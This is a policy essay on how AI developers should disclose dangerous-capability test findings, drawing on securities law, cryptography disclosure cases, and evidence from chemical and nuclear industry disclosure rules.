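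| Company | Business | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Internet security | +11% |
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | +10% |
| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | +8.5% |
| Coinbase | Cryptocurrency trading | −14% |
| Strategy | Holds large amounts of bitcoin | More than −17% |

None of these companies had made the discoveries, so the investor's test fits this case poorly. A developer's lawyers could reasonably decide that a weakness in cryptography is not material to the developer, even if it is extremely important to Coinbase's investors. Securities law would not normally require the developer to warn those investors.

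It may have mattered to Anthropic's investors too. The company sold shares to the public on November 19, according to a photo caption in ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), about two weeks before the NSA's warning. The joint statement says only that the discoveries came "in recent months", so people who bought shares that day can't tell from it whether Anthropic already knew about them. The company may have good security reasons for withholding the dates, but without them it is harder for investors to check what it should have told them.

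A disclosure rule for test findings would need to allow delays for national security, as the rule for cyberattacks does, and the government would need to record when the developer made each finding. People who receive confidential briefings should also have to stop trading the affected assets until the findings are public.

### What developers can publish safely

OpenAI made a fairly safe disclosure in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said its forthcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers. The public learned that the danger had grown and what the company was doing about it. The disclosure also showed attackers that the model was worth trying, but that its most useful capabilities were hard to reach.

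For most dangerous-capability evaluations, a developer could divide the information in a similar way:

| Information | What an outsider could do with it | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| The model crossed a named threshold | See that the danger has grown | Low once safeguards are working |
| The safeguards that followed | Ask whether they are strong enough | Low, if the developer does not explain how to detect or avoid them |
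| The overall size of the effect | Compare models | Moderate, since it also shows attackers which model to choose |
| The steps at which the model helped | Judge whether the test was realistic | High |
| Prompts, methods and successful attempts | Repeat the test | Very high |

This is close to the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, but timing matters as well as the type of information. If a developer announces that a model has crossed a threshold before the safeguards are ready, attackers may rush to use it. The developer should tell the regulator first and the public once the safeguards work. Waiting makes no sense if the model's weights are already public.

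Publications that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Under the mosaic principle, US courts sometimes let agencies withhold individually harmless information for this reason. An AI developer might name the type of pathogen in a model report, describe the laboratory step in a research paper and explain the prompting method in a conference talk. Someone at the developer needs to review all three together before it publishes the last one.

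### Checking a claim without its method

Readers can check a claim about cryptography more easily when the developer publishes everything. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk.

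*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily verify the HAWK attack. It ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so they could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but human experts may still have to confirm that the proof is about the right claim.

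An outsider could check a practical attack even without the code, by creating a new key and asking the developer to break it. That wouldn't work for an attack that is still too slow to carry out.

Google tried a more general solution in March 2026. Its researchers had designed a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects bitcoin among other things. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that they withheld the design but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the secret behind it. Roughly speaking, the proof showed that the secret design had passed a program's tests.

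The program had bugs. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits exploited them to "prove" that it had an even better design, which it did not. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but outsiders who trusted the first version were relying on Google's programmers to have written the program correctly.

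Secrecy did not protect the design for long either. Other researchers reproduced and improved it within about two months, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). They knew what to aim for because Google had published a proof that a better design existed, along with how efficient it was. The proof may still have been worth publishing, because no quantum computer can run the design yet and defenders needed to know that they had less time.

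Mathematical proofs would help much less with an uplift study. A proof could show that a developer had calculated an average correctly from secret data, but not that the novices were really novices or that the task resembled a step in making a pathogen. Somebody with the right expertise has to see the evidence to judge those things.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed on December 3 that the discovery behind the encryption warning was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's earlier research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not name the algorithms, but his confirmation gave people who distrusted the AI companies a second source.

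Whitehouse's confirmation was a limited check on the companies. The centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he did not say whether its own staff had reproduced the result. He also used the warning to insist that Britain's deadlines for changing cryptography were not optional, which was already the centre's policy.

A reviewer of AI tests could publish more than a verdict. For the uplift study described earlier, the reviewer could state how many people took part, whether the developer chose its threshold in advance, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and whether the new safeguards stopped the same kind of help. None of these details would reveal which prompts an attacker should use. Like METR, the reviewer should be free to say when a redaction was unjustified.

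## Does a duty to disclose change share prices, conduct or testing?

Keeping dangerous details out of a safety report is worthwhile only if the rest of the report does some good. Supporters of disclosure expect investors to pay less for shares in dangerous companies, and managers to make products safer so that they have less to report. But some economists warn that a company that must report bad results may prefer not to run the tests.

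Nearly all the evidence comes from older industries, mainly chemicals and nuclear power. California's AI law has been in force for less than a year, and Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, so there is little evidence from either yet.

### What an event study measures

Economists often use an event study to find out whether investors care about a piece of news. They predict what a company's shares would have returned on the day if the news had not come out, based on how the shares normally move with the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one, as *Conditional Methods in Event Studies* explains.

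Suppose a chemical company's shares usually move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. On the day of an accident at a competitor's plant, the market falls 1% and the company's shares fall 4%. The predicted fall was 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −2.8%. The shares might have fallen for an unrelated reason, so researchers average the results for many companies. But if the same accident hits a whole industry on one day, the companies' shares tend to move together, and 50 companies provide much less evidence than 50 separate events would.

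The method measures how much investors changed their estimate of the risk, not whether the new estimate is right. If news raised their estimate of the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the shares would fall by the same amount whether the true chance was 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000. The fall also reflects only what investors expect the company to lose, so it leaves out most of the harm to other people.

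### Shares after Bhopal and Three Mile Island

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) studied the shares of other chemical companies. Their shares lost value overall, but companies that had written more about environmental matters in their earlier financial reports lost less.

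Investors may have taken a fuller report as a sign that the company was ready for the stricter rules likely to follow. But companies that wrote more may also have been cleaner or better run, and investors may have been rewarding that. If so, forcing every company to write more would not have protected the dirtier or worse-run ones.

Two other studies found a similar pattern. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* found some evidence that chemical companies with fuller disclosures saw their share prices fall less when a 1986 law strengthened Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites. *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures* found that when cotton textile companies faced a new environmental standard, investors reacted less badly to those that had already published figures for the likely cost. Figures seem to prepare investors better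 than general warnings do, which counts against the vague risk factors that many companies write about AI.

*Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) found that other chemical producers' losses after Bhopal were small and that later gains completely offset them. Investors may have overreacted at first, or later good news may have lifted the shares. Either way, companies with fuller disclosures may only have avoided a loss that their competitors soon recovered.

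The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) studied the daily returns of US utilities and, according to Ferstl (2012), found significant negative abnormal returns, particularly for companies that had or were planning nuclear plants. *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* criticises their method. One difficulty is that an accident can change how closely a utility's shares follow the market, which makes predictions of its returns based on the earlier pattern wrong.

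*A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Accidents on US Utilities* found that companies already in trouble with the NRC lost more share value than others, as did those with reactors near large cities. Investors could tell these companies apart partly because the NRC's complaints were public. They have no comparable record for AI developers.

After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, TEPCO's shares lost more than 80% of their value in under four weeks. Ferstl studied nuclear producers and alternative energy companies in France, Germany, Japan and the United States. Price changes outside Japan are hard to interpret as judgements about safety. For example, Germany ordered its oldest reactors offline within days, so a German utility's shares could fall because of that political decision even if its reactors were no more dangerous than before.

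Ordinary bad news has a much smaller effect. *News Media as a Channel of Environmental Information Disclosure* found that negative environmental news cut a company's market value by 1.2% on average. For an AI developer worth $1 trillion, that would be $12 billion, or 12,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Investors in an AI developer might react quite differently, but even a much smaller fall would cost them more than the fine.

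### The first toxic-release data

Investors learn something new about the world from an accident, but a disclosure rule also has to work when there has been no accident and the only new information is what companies have reported.

The Toxics Release Inventory is a good test of what a duty to disclose changes. Congress created it in 1986 in response to the Bhopal disaster. Manufacturing plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release, and the EPA publishes the figures for each plant. The first figures came out in June 1989.

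*Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures. The reporting companies also lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the figures were published. There was no leak or explosion that day, and the companies had known their figures for months. An AI developer publishing a bad test result would be in a similar position.

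Investors don't react to every kind of pollution. Massier and Römer (2012) studied German companies when Europe published its own register of emissions. The companies' shares had negative abnormal returns, which emissions other than carbon dioxide could explain. Carbon dioxide emissions did not seem to lower returns at all. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that the reaction to the American data also varied by industry. One possible reason is that investors care most about pollution they expect the company to pay for, which is the same weakness the investor's test has with catastrophes.

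### Did pollution really fall?

According to the EPA, reported toxic releases fell by about 43% in the inventory's first eleven years. In 1991 the agency also challenged companies to cut emissions of 17 chemicals by a third, and then by half by 1995. *Toxic Substances* (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), an essay for the EPA's alumni association, reports that companies met both targets early. Progress later slowed, and total releases fell by only 7% between 2003 and 2013.

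Some of the early fall in reported releases may reflect changed estimates rather than less pollution. The law lets a plant use reasonable estimates if it has no measurements. Suppose a plant estimates that it releases 100,000 pounds of a solvent, then installs a meter and finds that the true figure is 60,000. Its reported releases fall by 40%, though its actual releases haven't changed.

A plant could also switch to a chemical that wasn't on the list, or send its waste somewhere else. In 1992, plants released about 3.2 billion pounds of listed chemicals and sent another 4.4 billion pounds off site for recycling, treatment or disposal, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994). No national record of toxic emissions existed before the inventory, so researchers can't check whether releases were already falling. The true reduction could have been much smaller than 43%.

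Even a real reduction might have had other causes, such as stricter air pollution rules. Bui notes in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* that earlier research on the inventory consisted mainly of share price studies. These studies can show that investors disliked the news, but not that it led a plant to install better equipment.

A comparison between states gives somewhat better evidence. California's Proposition 65 makes companies warn people about chemicals that cause cancer. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) cites David Roe's argument that this requirement led companies in California to cut such chemicals significantly more than companies elsewhere in the country. Nationwide changes can't explain that difference, though other Californian rules might.

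Trends in AI incident reports could be misleading in the same way as those in the inventory. A developer that monitored its agents less closely would find fewer incidents and appear safer. Reported uplift could likewise fall only because testers tried less hard to bring out the model's abilities.

The inventory probably had most of its effect because the EPA published figures for each plant, which let journalists name the worst polluters. The new AI laws also lack this feature. California and New York will publish only anonymised totals of AI incidents, so no developer will be embarrassed by having the most.

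### When it pays not to know

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that companies have more reason to investigate their products' risks if they don't have to disclose what they find. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) develops the idea in a mathematical model in which each company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the company announces good results and withholds bad ones.

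Buyers know that companies do this, so they trust a silent company less. But a company can still hide a bad result, because buyers can't tell it from a company that never ran the test. For this reason, buyers' distrust doesn't have the effect that an older theory predicted, which was to make nearly every company disclose its results to show that it was better than the worst.

Suppose a new product is equally likely to be fairly safe or fairly dangerous, and a $10 million test would show which. The figures in this example are invented, but they follow the model's logic.

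| Profit in $ millions, before paying for the test | Voluntary disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't test | 80 | 85 |
| The test shows that the product is safe | 120 | 120 |
| The test shows that it is dangerous | 80, because the company stays silent | 60 |
| Average if the company tests | 100 | 90 |
| What the test adds | 20 | 5 |

The test costs $10 million. If disclosure is voluntary, the test adds $20 million, so the company runs it. If disclosure is compulsory, the test adds only $5 million, so the company doesn't. An untested product earns slightly more under compulsory disclosure because buyers know that a silent company isn't hiding anything.

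Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information companies have, but voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more. Voluntary disclosure helps because buyers hear good news more often. That is a weak argument for keeping weapons tests private, because the authorities most need to hear about bad results.

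However, companies in the model decide how carefully to make a product before they learn how dangerous it is, so they can't use a bad result to improve it. An AI developer that gets a bad test result can still add better safeguards. Even if it kept the result secret, the public might then be safer than if it had never tested the system.

In the model, the problem disappears if companies are strictly liable, meaning they pay for any harm their products cause, however careful they were. Buyers who know they will get full compensation don't need to know the risk. But no AI developer could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe.

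The other solution is to regulate testing. Polinsky and Shavell say compulsory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could regulate testing perfectly. Actual test rules leave gaps. US regulations require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test how toxic its smoke is.

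### Thousands of untested chemicals

Chemical companies have had to report substantial risks since 1977, but for decades the law rarely made them look for any. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance*, a National Research Council study in the early 1980s found that companies had not done even basic toxicity tests on 78% of the chemicals sold in the largest amounts. *Toxic Ignorance* found no significant improvement 13 years later.

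GAO reported in 1994 that companies introducing new chemicals didn't have to test them either, and generally chose not to. Wagner explains why companies were better off not knowing. Safety tests are expensive, and a good result never completely clears a product, because the product may still cause a harm that nobody tested for. A bad result does lasting damage to the product's reputation and can help injured people win a lawsuit, since they usually have to prove that the product harmed them.

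These reasons would apply even without a duty to report. The untested chemicals therefore fit Shavell's theory but don't show how much testing the duty discouraged. To measure that, researchers would need to compare these companies with similar ones that didn't have the duty. The duty didn't stop all testing, because companies went on sending the EPA hundreds of reports a year.

The EPA could order tests but seldom managed to. By 1990 it had complete test data for only six of the more than 60,000 chemicals on its inventory, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990). The number had risen to 22 by June 1991 (GAO, 1991). Before ordering tests, the agency had to show that a chemical might be dangerous, which was difficult without test results. The EPA Administrative Law Reporter (2000) quotes a complaint that the agency "must already have data in order to show that it needs data". The Reporter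 also describes a 1996 proposal to test 21 air pollutants. The EPA extended the comment period five times and had not issued a final rule four years later.

Public embarrassment led to faster action. After *Toxic Ignorance* appeared in 1997, the EPA and the chemical industry's trade association checked its findings and confirmed them. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*, they then helped to design a voluntary programme to test 2,800 chemicals within five years instead of the 40 previously expected. The fund was describing its own success, and GAO later said in *Chemical Regulation* that it was unclear whether the programme would produce enough information to judge the risks. In 2016, Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests.

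The fund had publicized missing tests rather than bad results. Somebody could do the same for AI by listing the dangerous-capability evaluations that developers had not run on each leading model, and developers can't avoid that kind of publicity by not testing.

### The EPA's 1991 amnesty

High penalties can also discourage companies from searching their files for old studies that they should have reported. Some chemical companies told the EPA around 1990 that its fines had this effect. The maximum fine was then $25,000 a day, so a single study reported a year late could in theory cost a company about $9 million.

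The agency responded with a one-time amnesty, set out in the EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that joined had to search its files and hand over everything reportable. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects on people and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. A company with only animal studies would reach that limit at the 167th and pay nothing for the rest.

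The normal penalties still applied if a company decided that a study wasn't reportable and the EPA later disagreed. The agency also promised to pursue companies that didn't take part. It first gave participants about six months, then extended the deadline into 1992.

About 125 companies joined and submitted thousands of studies, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Some studies may have been late because of honest confusion. The EPA had found companies discounting serious results after weighing them against other evidence, when they should have reported them at once.

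The amnesty is good evidence that companies had been withholding a lot of information, and that smaller, predictable penalties helped persuade them to disclose it. But the companies had already paid for these studies, so the amnesty doesn't show that lower penalties would have led them to run new ones. An agency also can't repeat the offer often, because companies would learn to wait for the next one.

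### Would AI developers test less?

A reporting duty could discourage some AI tests, probably the most informative ones. Suppose an uplift study costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of producing a result that delays a model's release and loses the developer $500 million in revenue. The expected loss is $50 million, 25 times the cost of the study. A developer that cared only about money would skip the study and run a multiple-choice exam, which would be less likely to trigger a report.

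Most of that cost comes from the delay rather than the report. US regulators can't currently stop a release, so a developer might lose little by reporting to them confidentially. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, companies avoid tests because a bad result would put buyers off, which can't happen if buyers never see it. A duty to publish results should therefore deter testing more than a duty to send them to an agency, unless the agency is likely to act on them.

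AI developers also have reasons to test their products that many chemical companies lacked. They need the results to decide which safeguards a model requires, and some have promised to run such tests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own alignment tests. But voluntary testing has been uneven even without a duty to report bad results. The DeepSeek-V3 report, for example, included no safety evaluation.

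Nobody has measured whether the new AI laws have changed how much developers test. That would be hard because outsiders have no full list of the tests developers ran before the laws took effect. California could start by asking each large developer, in confidence, how many uplift studies it ran each year and which ones it planned but cancelled.

Until there is such evidence, it is safer to require the important tests as well as the reports. A rule could name the dangers that a developer must test for, how often, and how hard the testers must try to bring out the model's abilities. Fixed tests would go out of date, and a developer might run only the tests the rule required and skip others that matter. Letting outside testers choose some of the tasks could make it harder to skip them.

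Even thorough compulsory testing will miss some dangers. Wagner cites a study that found that 20% of new drugs turned out, within 25 years, to have serious or life-threatening side effects that were unknown or undisclosed when the FDA approved them.

A rule could also encourage testing by treating every untested product as though it had failed. In the earlier example, the company skipped the test because an untested product earned $85 million. Under this rule, the company would earn only $60 million without the test and an average of $90 million with it, before paying for the test. The test would then add $30 million and cost $10 million, so the company would run it. An AI developer that hadn't run an uplift study would have to guard its model's weights and restrict access to the model as if the study had found dangerous uplift.

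The amnesty suggests a further change, for information that developers already hold. The deadline in Moran's bill starts on discovery, so a developer that searches its old logs may face deadlines for several incidents at once, while one that never looks is less likely to face any. Developers would have more reason to search if penalties were low and fixed for late reports that come from their own searches, and much higher for incidents that somebody else discovers.
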